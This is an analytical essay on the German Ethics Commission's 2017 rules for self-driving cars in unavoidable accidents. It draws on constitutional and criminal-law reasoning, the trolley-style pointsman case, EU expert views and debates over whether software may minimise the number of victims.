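# Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated Driving: dilemma situations and the weighing of lives

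## The Commission, its three rules and the German law behind them

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts that advised Germany's transport minister in 2016 and 2017 on the conditions under which cars may drive themselves. Its best-known work concerns unavoidable accidents, in which someone will be harmed whichever way a self-driving car steers. A human driver reacts to such a situation in a fraction of a second, and a court may review the reaction afterwards. The engineers of a self-driving car have to consider these situations in advance, and whatever they decide applies to every vehicle that runs their software. Three of the Commission's twenty rules, numbers 5, 8 and 9, concern what they may decide.

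The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the panel in July 2016, according to Christoph Luetge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Luetge, a business ethicist, was one of its fourteen members. The panel first met on 30 September 2016. Dobrindt and the chairman, Udo Di Fabio, presented its guidelines in Berlin on 20 June 2017, as acatech, the German academy of engineering, announced that day in *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

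Di Fabio had been a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether German laws are compatible with the constitution, the Basic Law. The Ethics Commission's final report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists fourteen members, including Di Fabio, a criminal lawyer, a scholar of internet law and a former federal public prosecutor. The members from ethics and religion were Luetge, the philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Three more came from computing, engineering and the study of technology's effects on society. The other four were a senior manager each from Daimler and Volkswagen and the heads of the motorists' club ADAC and of the federation of consumer organisations, while no association of pedestrians or cyclists was represented.

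The members split the work among five groups and met five times in full session. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf chaired the group on "situations involving unavoidable harm". In January 2017 the Commission heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations. On another day the members rode in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. They considered cars that can do all the driving, either under defined conditions of road, speed and weather (Level 4 on the industry's scale) or everywhere (Level 5). They acknowledged that no car at the time could reliably forecast the consequences of a crash and compare one harm with another, but chose to judge the question before the technology existed.

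The Commission could only give advice, and a manufacturer who ignored rule 9 in 2017 broke no statute by doing so. In August of that year, the German federal government welcomed the report in an action plan sent to parliament and promised a legal framework that would make the principles for unavoidable accidents binding (Bundesregierung, 2017). Parliament adopted some of these principles in 2021.

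### The wording of the rules

Rule 5 covers what happens before an accident becomes unavoidable. Automated vehicles should avoid accidents as far as this is practically possible. Designers must also build the technology so that critical situations do not arise. The Commission counts among these dilemma situations, in which a vehicle has to "decide" (the quotation marks are the Commission's) which of two evils to bring about. The English text calls these evils "between which there can be no trade-off". The German, *nicht abwägungsfähig*, is more exact and means that the two cannot be weighed against each other. A third sentence lists the means, which include limiting the car to traffic it can handle, sensors, brakes, warning signals and "intelligent" roads. The last sentence calls for software that drives defensively, looks ahead and spares the more vulnerable road users.

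Rule 7 applies once all these precautions have failed. Protecting human life then has the highest priority, and programmers must, as far as is technically feasible, let the car damage property or injure animals if that prevents injury to people. The Ethics Commission had doubts about such a general instruction, because damage to some property, such as a road tanker full of oil or a large city's power supply, can itself hurt people. It adopted the rule anyway, reasoning that a simple instruction that engineers can implement and that prevents the most harm in most cases is better than a refined one they cannot yet build.

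Rule 8 concerns what the Commission calls genuine dilemmas, meaning decisions between "one human life and another" (in German, more bluntly, *Leben gegen Leben*, life against life). Elsewhere in the report, the members use "dilemma" loosely, even for a choice between a person and a piece of property. Under rule 8, genuine dilemmas depend on the particular situation, including "unpredictable" behaviour by the people in it. The Commission concludes that they are therefore not *eindeutig normierbar*, and that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The official translation of the German phrase, "clearly standardized", suggests technical standards, but the phrase means more broadly that no general norm fits these cases without ambiguity.

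In the third sentence of rule 8, the Commission repeats that engineers must design systems to avoid accidents. It adds that they cannot build in an assessment of consequences good enough to replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver capable of moral judgement. Under criminal law, the Commission notes, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, "but he would not necessarily be acting culpably". Lawyers reach such verdicts in retrospect and take special circumstances into account, so the Commission holds that one cannot readily turn these verdicts into general judgements made beforehand, or into software. At the end of the rule, it expresses a wish for an independent public agency to collect and study the experience of real accidents.

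Rule 9 is the shortest of the three and the hardest to translate. It has four sentences.

The first rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents, so a car must not spare someone because she is a child.

The second reads in full *Eine Aufrechnung von Opfern ist untersagt*. The English version, a ban on offsetting victims "against one another", is accurate but loses the association with debt. *Aufrechnung* is the ordinary legal word for setting one debt off against another, which cancels both up to the amount of the smaller one. The Commission rejects treating people this way, as if the survival of two made good the death of one.

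In the third sentence, the Commission says that general programming to reduce the number of people hurt *kann vertretbar sein*, which the translators render as "may be justifiable". Justification is a technical term in German criminal law, where a justified act is a lawful one. *Vertretbar* is weaker and describes a position that a reasonable person can defend, and *kann* ("may") weakens the claim further. The Bundesregierung, summarising the rule for parliament, changed *kann* to *könnte* ("could") and made the permission depend on the narrow conditions set by the prohibitions around it. The most disputed point in the report is how the Commission can ban offsetting and still allow programming that reduces the number of people hurt.

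The fourth sentence forbids people who take part in generating the risks of mobility from sacrificing *Unbeteiligte*, translated in the English text as "non-involved parties". The English is misleading, since anyone hit by a car is involved in the accident in the everyday sense. The German term refers to people who had no share in creating the danger that now threatens them.

The rules apply in order. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a self-driving car on a narrow street. Under rule 5, the designers should already have made the car slow down and keep its distance so that it can stop. If it cannot stop, under rule 7 it should swerve into an empty parked van, or even towards a dog, rather than hit the cyclist. Rules 8 and 9 apply only if every remaining path leads to a person, and the dilemma is genuine only if every path is likely to kill. The Commission clearly hoped that good engineering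 would make such dilemmas very rare. For those that remain, it relied on two ideas that German lawyers had worked out long before when discussing planes and trains.

### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to respect and protect it. The courts have long explained this to mean that the state must not turn a person into a mere object of its action. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), on the Aviation Security Act, addresses how this applies when lives are at stake on both sides.

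The Act was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a hijacking in Germany. In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over the banks of Frankfurt and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and alone, and landed without resistance. Two years later parliament passed the Act, which allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane as a last resort, after attempts to warn it, divert it and force it to land. It had to be apparent that someone meant to use the plane to kill people and that force was the only way to prevent this. Six people who flew often, privately and for work, complained to the Court that the Act allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

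The Court declared the provision void for two reasons. The Basic Law does not allow the federal government to use military weapons against a disaster of this sort, and the provision violated the right to life in Article 2(2), read together with human dignity. Passengers and crew in a hijacked plane can do nothing to change their situation. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and a state that shoots them down also treats them as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". By deciding over their lives unilaterally, the state denies them the value that belongs to every human being as such.

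The judges rejected several arguments for shooting down the plane. One was that people who board a plane accept the risk of being shot down, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". A more serious argument was that the passengers would die anyway. The judges answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and that nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers will die. Pilots and cabin crew had told them that such decisions would rest on suspicion, formed within minutes from poor information. The government also could not rely on its duty to protect the people in the target area, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means and the people on board have the same claim to protection.

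The holding has two limits. First, the Court had no objection on grounds of dignity to shooting down a plane with nobody on board, or with only the attackers. Making attackers bear the consequences of what they freely set in motion treats them as responsible persons rather than as objects. The judges therefore distinguished between people who create a danger and people who are in its path. The last sentence of rule 9 makes a similar distinction, although riding in a self-driving car is very different from hijacking a plane. Second, the judgment concerns what a legislature may permit. The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister or pilot who shot down a plane anyway.

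In its commentary on rule 9, the Ethics Commission adopts the core of this reasoning, that innocent people would become mere instruments if they were sacrificed for other potential victims. It admits that the position is "not without controversy" in constitutional law and in ethics, referring to the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, but says lawmakers should observe it regardless. This is closer to respect for settled law than to a proof that the Court was right. The members also thought that software written before anyone knows who the victims will be differs in important ways from an order to fire on a particular plane.

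### Unlawful but not culpable

The Court left open how to judge an individual who acts anyway. German criminal law has a standard illustration of this question, which Hans Welzel published in 1951, developing an earlier example by Karl Engisch. The Commission cites Welzel in a footnote and, in the German text, calls such situations the *Weichensteller-Fall*, the case of the pointsman. The English translation replaces this with "trolley problem", the name of a later debate in English-speaking philosophy about which choice is morally right and why. Welzel asked instead whether a man who has already made the choice is guilty of a crime.

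A goods wagon has broken loose on a mountain railway and is racing down the valley towards a passenger train. If it stays on its track, it will kill a great many people. A railway official sees this and at the last moment switches the wagon onto the only siding, where workers are unloading another wagon. The runaway wagon kills three of them, which the official knew would happen.

Liane Wörner, in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (2019), an article on the criminal liability of programmers, goes through the case as a German court would. The first step is to decide whether the official's conduct fits the definition of an offence. It does so three times, because he knowingly killed three people.

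The second step is to ask whether anything justifies the killings, since a justified act is lawful. Self-defence does not apply, because a runaway wagon is not an unlawful attack by anybody. The remaining defence is necessity under section 34 of the Criminal Code. There was a present danger to life and no other way to avert it, but section 34 also requires that the interest the official protects *substantially* outweigh the one he damages. On the prevailing view among German lawyers, lives cannot be weighed against each other, either by quality (travellers against labourers) or by quantity (fifty against three), so the defence fails and the official has acted unlawfully. Wörner traces the principle that each life counts for itself directly to Article 1(1). She adds, borrowing an example from the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden, that if numbers could justify killing, a surgeon might take the organs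 of one healthy person to save five patients.

Leaving the points alone would therefore have been lawful, however many people died on the train. Even if the official's post gave him a special duty to protect the passengers, nobody could demand that he fulfil it by killing the workers. Another of Joerden's examples shows that the result does not depend on the numbers. A runaway wagon is carrying five people towards a munitions train, and five workers are standing on the siding. The official still may not divert the wagon, because interfering with uninvolved people requires a substantially weightier interest, and five lives do not outweigh five others. The law forbids him to divert it whether the two sides weigh the same or lives cannot be weighed at all.

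The third step is to decide culpability, meaning whether the person can be blamed for the wrong he did. Section 35 of the Criminal Code excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to save his own life or that of a relative or another person close to him. It does not cover the official, because the travellers are strangers to him. Courts and scholars also recognise an unwritten excuse, the *übergesetzlicher entschuldigender Notstand* or "supra-statutory" excusing necessity, for a person caught in a tragic situation with no way out. Under this excuse, the official goes unpunished. Wörner is uneasy about this because parliament limited the excuse in section 35 to people who save themselves or those close to them, and the unwritten excuse undercuts that decision. The unwritten excuse is not available to a driver who causes the emergency by speeding and then cannot stop.

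The excuse spares the official punishment, but the three killings remain wrongs. Being excused does not mean that he may do it again or that others should follow his example. German law allows self-defence against any unlawful attack, so a worker on the siding who saw the official reach for the lever could in principle use force to stop him. The worker could not do so if the act were justified.

Wörner notes that some criminal lawyers have begun to reconsider the ban on weighing lives where the numbers are very unequal, say one against a hundred. The writers she cites for this include Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm. In rule 8, however, the Commission kept to the traditional position. It treats a driver who kills one person to save several like Welzel's official. The driver has done wrong, but a court may decline to blame him. Wörner argues that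 this leniency is for someone acting in the emergency itself under extreme mental pressure, which a programmer who works the case out beforehand does not face.

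## Genuine dilemmas and why the Commission would not have them programmed

Suppose a self-driving car comes round a bend and a motorcyclist has just fallen in its lane. The car is too close to stop, and a pedestrian is standing on the only strip of road beside the motorcyclist. Every manoeuvre the car could make is likely to kill someone, so this is a genuine dilemma under rule 8. If a parked van were on that strip instead of the pedestrian, rule 7 would settle the matter.

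Ordinary driving also shifts danger from one person to another. A car that leaves a cyclist an extra half metre when overtaking lowers the risk to the cyclist and slightly raises the risk to oncoming traffic, but a death is unlikely either way. In a genuine dilemma, someone will probably die whatever the car does. Much of the disagreement about rule 8 is over whether this makes dilemmas a separate kind of problem or only an extreme case of ordinary risk.

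### Keeping the car out of dilemmas

Rule 5 requires designers to deal with what happens before the bend. They can restrict a Level 4 car to roads where it can see far enough. Better sensors give it more time to react, and better brakes shorten its stopping distance. A warning signal may make the pedestrian step back, and "intelligent" roadside equipment could alert the car to someone hidden behind a lorry.

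Defensive driving needs no new equipment. Once the brakes act, a car that slows at 8 metres per second squared, a realistic figure for a dry road, stops within about 12 metres from 50 km/h and just over 4 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the car in the example might well have stopped before reaching the motorcyclist.

Avoidance has improved greatly since 2017. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, calculated in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The calculation covers 271 million driverless miles, and the difference is even larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars were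 still in about 185 injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage over about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Where a company lets its cars drive may therefore matter a good deal, as the Commission assumed in rule 5. None of these figures measures how many of the remaining crashes involved a choice between people.

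The Ethics Commission did not rule out that cars might one day stop having accidents, but it expected accidents to continue as long as very different vehicles share the road without being connected to one another.

### The argument of rule 8

In Rule 8, the Commission concludes that no programme for genuine dilemmas is beyond ethical question. It reasons that the right choice depends on the situation, and that nobody can readily turn a court's decision to excuse a driver after the fact into a general instruction.

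Genuine dilemmas depend on the situation, but that alone does not justify the Commission's objection to programming them. Conflicts between people and property also depend on the situation, yet rule 7 simply puts people first, despite exceptions such as the oil tanker. A critic can ask why the Commission did not also accept a simple default for genuine dilemmas, such as braking as hard as possible and staying in the lane.

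The best reply is that rule 7 starts from a ranking almost everyone accepts. A person matters more than a van, and the oil tanker is an exception. German law recognises no ranking between two people, so there is no normal case to which the hard ones could be exceptions. On this reading, rule 8 rests more on the equality of lives than on the variety of situations.

The Commission also mentions "unpredictable" behaviour, as when the pedestrian jumps aside into the car's new path. But people are unpredictable whenever a car overtakes them, and engineers still program overtaking. A better reason is the Commission's admission that cars could not yet reliably forecast the consequences of a crash, so any programmed choice between victims would be a guess. This reason holds only while the technology is this limited, whereas the Commission's claim that no system can replace a responsible driver's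 moral judgement reads like a matter of principle.

The argument that excusing an act does not justify requiring it is harder to attack. The law may excuse Welzel's railway official, but it still treats his conduct as wrong, so a lawmaker who made that conduct the rule for every car would be ordering something the law treats as wrong.

One objection in the legal literature is that criminal-law cases are a poor guide to programming cars. Welzel and other criminal lawyers were asking whether to punish one person for a past act, whereas lawmakers must decide in advance, and for everyone, how a whole fleet should be programmed. On this view, neither the official's excuse nor its limits can establish whether cars should swerve. Manufacturers will make that decision if parliament does not.

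The Commission had already conceded part of this by separating judgements made *ex post* (afterwards, on the facts of the case) from rules made *ex ante* (in advance). It concluded that there was no good general rule, while its critics conclude that parliament should write one. One point in the Commission's favour is that the official's act was found unlawful because of the equal worth of the people on both tracks, regardless of the pressure he was under. A legislature has to respect that equal worth as well. The question about offsetting is whether this still prevents a lawmaker from counting lives before anyone knows who the victims will be.

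Rule 8 is also weaker than a ban. In it the Commission claims only that no programme for genuine dilemmas is ethically unquestionable, while in rule 9 it writes "strictly prohibited". A manufacturer could program a car for genuine dilemmas, comply with rule 9 and defend its choice against reasonable criticism.

Manufacturers face such criticism even if they write no dilemma programme, because the car's other software still determines what it does. If that software can only brake and keep to the lane, the car runs over the motorcyclist, and its engineers knew beforehand that it would hit whoever was in front of it. The Commission could answer that braking in the lane singles nobody out, much as Welzel's official may lawfully leave the points unswitched. But the manufacturer put the car on the road, whereas the official did not build the wagon or send it down the mountain.

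To explain who is responsible for such a death, the Ethics Commission compares collision-avoidance systems with airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk. This gives engineers a reason to work on prevention, but it does not settle what the car should do at the bend. In *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, the Science Media Center's collection of expert reactions to the report, Hermann Winner, a professor of vehicle engineering in Darmstadt, complained that rule 8 in particular offers hardly any concrete guidance for programming.

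### The cliff road and the argument from autonomy

In its explanatory chapters, the Ethics Commission adds an argument that does not depend on criminal law. It gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing in its path. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make this choice instead.

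The Commission objects that even if the programmer chooses what most people might consider right, someone else has then decided about the driver's death, in general terms and without an intuitive grasp of the situation. It appeals to Kant's idea that a person's freedom lies in moral self-determination. People whose life-or-death decisions are made by a programmer would lose their autonomy and become "heteronomous", subject to a law that others have made for them. The Commission also fears a paternalistic state that prescribes the "correct" ethical course through software. It concludes only that such a development "has to be viewed critically", which again falls short of a ban.

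The argument from autonomy is strongest when the life at stake is that of the person in the car. A man who chooses to give up his life for children does something different from a man whose car makes that choice for him. But the children have no say whether the driver or the programmer decides, so the driver's autonomy is no reason to prefer his decision about their lives. The argument has little force in the example of the bend, where neither possible victim is in the car.

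It is also doubtful that a driver exercises much self-determination in half a second. The Commission itself calls the driver's reaction intuitive, although the Kantian freedom it invokes is a matter of reason. A passenger who had thought about the question at home and chosen a setting in advance would arguably be more autonomous, but would also be deciding whether the children live or die. If the objection is that other people make the decision, it also applies to a car without a dilemma programme, because other people decided that the car should brake and stay in its lane. The argument is therefore a good one against a state that orders people's cars to sacrifice them, but a much weaker one against programming in general.

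### Dilemmas as the extreme end of everyday risk

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), written by an expert group advising the European Commission, defines a dilemma more broadly than the German Commission does. Its definition covers a critical situation in which the car will inevitably harm at least one person or group, whether by injury or death, and the car's behaviour determines which. The group declined to list the right outcomes, although its chairman, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, was known for surveys that asked the public whom a self-driving car should save.

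In their view, it may be impossible to say when a car passes from managing risks to facing a dilemma. They therefore treat dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management" and judge the whole sequence of events that led to the crash. They consider the car's behaviour acceptable by default if, throughout, it followed the group's ethical and legal principles and distributed risk fairly, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

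Bonnefon and colleagues judge whether the distribution is fair by comparing the harm a group suffers with its time on the road. If, hypothetically, cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours spent in traffic but 10% of the deaths, they would bear twice their share. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, provided total harm to other road users does not rise.

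Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, writes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that members did not regard dilemmas as the only or the most urgent ethical issue in road safety. They placed dilemmas under the general heading of justice on the road.

Neither the German Commission nor the European group prescribes who should be hit, and Bonnefon and colleagues think it may be impermissible to let a car actively decide to collide with a specific individual. But the European group has a better answer to the objection that a car always does something in a dilemma. It says the car's behavior there follows from a policy for normal traffic, which regulators can examine beforehand.

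But the hard choice may now be built into the driving policy itself. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes planning software that scores each possible path by several measures, including the total risk to everyone and the risk to the person worst off, and then weights the scores. Suppose one path gives a single person a 90% chance of dying, and another gives each of two people a 50% chance. Software that minimises total risk takes the first path, because it has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1.0. Software that minimises the risk to the worst-off person takes the second, where nobody's risk exceeds 50%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the case in advance, perhaps without thinking of it as a dilemma.

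Researchers have meanwhile turned to situations in which nobody need be hurt. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes existing safety benchmarks, such as those for a car that suddenly cuts in, as ethically straightforward because good driving benefits everyone. Everyday situations in which interests conflict are harder. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that cuts in front of a slower one. The first car may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe even though it feels dangerous to the people in the second, so the paper proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective.

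This work makes it harder to argue that no general norm can cover genuine dilemmas, since such planners apply general norms to every situation. It does not refute the weaker claim that the results will be open to ethical question, because people can reasonably disagree about the weights and about whose view of the risk should count.

### The agency that rule 8 calls for

The Commission wanted an independent agency, and one name it suggested was the Federal Bureau for the Investigation of Accidents Involving Automated Transport Systems. Winner supported the idea in comments to the Science Media Center, arguing that only reviewing real accidents can reveal whether an algorithm has disadvantaged some groups of victims. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise want the outcomes of dilemmas recorded and reviewed, so that developers can update the software.

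Germany does not appear to have created such an agency. The transport ministry came closest with a draft law in 2025, under which the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) would have investigated every accident involving an automated vehicle, even those without injuries. Its investigators could have entered business premises and removed data storage devices. The carmakers' association (VDA) objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2025) that the rule would cover scratched paint and parking bumps, and that cars already report such incidents to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). It wanted investigations only after injuries or serious property damage.

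In Damm (2026), *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, the KBA's president described the bill that then went to parliament. The statement, written for a committee hearing that February, lists seven measures, none of which would create an investigation agency. BASt would gain automated access to the vehicle register for its in-depth research on road accidents. Both BASt and the KBA answer to the transport ministry, and the KBA also approves the vehicles whose accidents it learns about.

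## Offsetting victims and reducing the number of injuries

Rule 9 bans offsetting victims but adds that general programming to reduce the number of people hurt may be justifiable. A manufacturer could reasonably ask whether a car may then steer towards one person to avoid three. The Ethics Commission answers this question in section 1.6 of its report.

### How the Commission combines the ban and the permission

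The members argue that a modern constitutional state imposes absolute bans only in borderline cases, such as the torture of people in custody. Good consequences cannot justify these acts, because the acts themselves are incompatible with the values of the constitution. The members put the sacrifice of innocent people in the same category, following the judgment on hijacked planes.

The members consider software written in advance a different case. Welzel's railway official can see the workers on the siding, whereas a programmer has only forecasts of how likely various injuries are and does not know who will suffer them. The members conclude that a programme could be justified if it protects people ahead of property, avoids deaths ahead of injuries and aims to minimise the number of people hurt or killed. It must also reduce the risk to every road user equally. When it was written, such a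 programme was in the interest even of the people it later kills, because nobody could know who they would be.

The philosophers Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already made this argument in their 2015 article *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*. They argue that even someone who does not judge acts by their results alone can accept software that weighs potential victims against one another, because it reduces everyone's chance of becoming a victim. Nida-Rümelin later addressed the Commission.

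The Commission draws a comparison with compulsory vaccination. A vaccination law lowers everybody's risk of infection, but the vaccine will seriously harm a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, adds waiting lists for donor organs and the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. In each case the law distributes a risk of death in advance, which she considers compatible with human dignity as long as the distribution is fair.

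The comparison with vaccination is imperfect because a doctor who vaccinates a child does not choose which child will react badly, but when a car has to hit either one pedestrian or three, its programming determines who is hit, even if the programmers never knew the victim. Vaccination is therefore a better argument for allowing self-driving cars on the road, despite the accidents that remain, than for programming them to steer toward the smaller group.

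The Commission refuses to infer from its own argument that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. It holds that if an automated vehicle kills or seriously injures someone, that is a wrong without exception. Nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them.

But if every such death is a wrong, manufacturers might fear having to answer for each one. The Commission's comparison with airbags is meant to remove this fear by limiting their liability to what they could reasonably have prevented. German criminal lawyers have a similar notion, "permitted risk". Brian Valerius explains in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (ed. Hilgendorf, 2017) that people who observe all their duties of care are not liable even for harm they cause. What those duties require depends on the current state of science and technology, and written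 guidelines are only an indication of it.

The comparison with an airbag that inflates improperly fits faulty sensors and forecasts that turn out wrong much better than it fits deliberate choices. Software that steers towards one person to spare three is working as its makers intended.

### What equal risk requires

An invented example shows how much the condition matters. A million people use the roads, and 100 of them die each year in accidents with self-driving cars that simply brake in their lane. 900,000 people usually travel in groups and 100,000 usually travel alone. Everyone starts with the same 1 in 10,000 annual risk of dying in such an accident. Three programmes for unavoidable accidents would each cut the deaths to 60 a year.

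| | Deaths among group travellers | Deaths among lone travellers | Total deaths | Group risk per 10,000 | Lone risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Programme A | 54 | 6 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Programme B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Programme C | 52 | 8 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

Programme A meets the condition, since everyone's risk falls from 1 to 0.6 in 10,000. Programme B saves just as many lives but doubles the risk to people who travel alone, so it does not meet the condition. These people have no reason to agree to it in advance, even though nobody knows which of them will die.

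A programme that always steered towards the smaller group could easily produce figures like B's. Böning and Canny (2021), in *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving*, distinguish such a programme from one that lowers everyone's risk equally, and they think only the second avoids sacrificing one predetermined group for another. By contrast, von Ungern-Sternberg regards membership of the larger or smaller group as a coincidence. This is true of a single accident, but over a whole year people who nearly always travel alone would be in the smaller group more often. They may also already be more likely to die in a crash. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites a finding that when two cars collide, a driver without a passenger is 14% more likely to die than a driver with one, because the passenger's weight makes the car heavier.

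Programme C is harder to judge. It reduces everyone's risk, but by 42% for group travellers and only 20% for lone travellers, which is not an "equal measure". However, the Commission set this condition so that the programme would be in everybody's interest, and C is better for everybody than braking in lane. That reason therefore supports a weaker condition than the one the members wrote. The weaker condition also fits rule 5 better, because software that takes special care of pedestrians and cyclists, as rule 5 requires, will reduce their risk more than it reduces the risk to people in cars.

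The members also do not specify the baseline from which the risk must fall. Suppose that human drivers had caused 300 deaths a year in the example, or 3 per 10,000 people in each group. Programme B would then make even lone travellers safer than human driving does, because their risk would fall from 3 to 2 per 10,000. It fails only when compared with other software. A manufacturer that could choose the baseline could make almost any programme pass.

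### Diverting danger and choosing among people already in danger

Welzel's workers were safe until the official switched the points. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) discusses a different situation, described by the German jurist Josef Kohler in 1915. A motorist can no longer stop in time but can still steer. People are straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether the law could punish the driver for killing A when B or C would have died if he had driven straight on, and answered "certainly not".

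The Ethics Commission distinguishes its ban on offsetting victims from cases in which several people are already in imminent danger. If all that matters is to save as many innocent people as possible, the members write, it would appear reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people. They admit that they did not bring this discussion to a satisfactory end or reach a consensus on every point. The Commission therefore has no settled position on the question that manufacturers most need answered, and it recommends in-depth studies.

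The easiest case of this kind is one in which swerving leaves nobody worse off. Three people are lying in the car's lane, and all of them will die if the car drives straight on. If it moves half a metre to the left, it will kill only one of them, who would have died anyway. It is hard to see an objection to this, although the Federal Constitutional Court refused to treat the passengers of a hijacked plane as already lost.

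In Kohler's case, A would have lived if the driver had gone straight on, so A is in danger only in the sense that the car can reach him. The same is true of the workers on Welzel's siding once the official has his hand on the lever. The difference between diverting danger and choosing among people already in danger is therefore much less clear than the Commission's wording suggests.

According to von Ungern-Sternberg, a legislature can define who counts as being in danger. The definition could cover everyone the car can reach, even on private land, or only road users, including those on pavements and cycle paths. It could also be limited to people on the carriageway or in the car's own lane. If only people in the car's lane counted, the car could never leave that lane to hit fewer people, and everyone would know where it was going. If everyone within reach counted, hardly anyone near an accident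 would be considered safe, and the ban on diverting danger would rarely apply.

### Does the report contradict itself?

Von Ungern-Sternberg calls the Commission's findings on numbers of victims "rather cryptic". Kirchmair believes the members could not agree on a consistent explanation. The members invoke the ruling on hijacked planes, then say that software is different because its victims are unknown, but still refuse to offset lives, and finally reopen the question for people already in danger.

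In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) read rule 9 more charitably, distinguishing between choosing a general setting and choosing between particular people. On their reading, engineers may not derive a setting from decisions about individual victims, but they may choose one that reduces injuries overall.

This removes the contradiction in principle, but the car still applies the general setting to particular people. Although an instruction to "hit the smaller number" names nobody, it sends the car towards a lone pedestrian rather than a group. The Commission would have to say either that such an instruction is not "general programming" or that the programme is permissible while the killings that follow from it are wrong. The airbag comparison suggests the latter. That position is coherent, but it means approving software knowing that it will sometimes kill people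 in a way the Commission considers wrong.

Böning and Canny reject the argument from unknown victims because the statute on shooting down hijacked planes, which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down, did not name any victims either. They also fear a slippery slope, since artificial intelligence always makes decisions that are non-individualised in this sense. One can take their objection further. Most people are sometimes in a plane and often in a building that a plane could hit, so the statute might also have lowered everybody's risk in advance, yet the Court still found it incompatible with human dignity. Not knowing the victims' names therefore cannot be the only reason for treating software differently.

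Hilgendorf connects the prevailing German view that lives cannot be weighed with the decision, after 1945, to make the individual the purpose of the whole legal order. Courts at the time faced the question in practice when directors of psychiatric institutions, on trial for their part in the Nazi murder of patients, claimed that they had given up some patients to save many more. The courts considered whether to excuse them but did not declare such killings lawful. Someone who believes lives cannot be weighed will not be persuaded by the argument that offsetting benefits everyone in advance, just as an opponent of torture would not accept a general policy of torture even if it made everyone safer.

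### Kirchmair's argument from human rights

Kirchmair bases his argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. In his view, the article neither forbids nor requires software that saves the larger number, but the state must justify whatever it does. If the state bans such software, more people die than necessary. If it requires the software, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. If it leaves the question unregulated, as in the 2021 Act, manufacturers decide. Choosing at random would still lead to more deaths overall than saving the larger group.

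He gives two reasons for treating cars differently from hijacked planes. First, people on the roads form a community of risk because they all face similar dangers every day, whereas the passengers of a hijacked plane and the spectators in a stadium have no such connection. Second, road users could agree to protect the larger group if they did not know which group they would be in, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance.

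Kirchmair's other reason is that a car rarely has to choose between certain deaths. It compares probabilities of avoiding harm, and a person in its path may survive. He cites the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted Russia's use of gas against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre, although the gas also endangered the hostages, because they had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. A pedestrian who is hit so that others may live gains nothing, so the precedent is weaker than it first appears.

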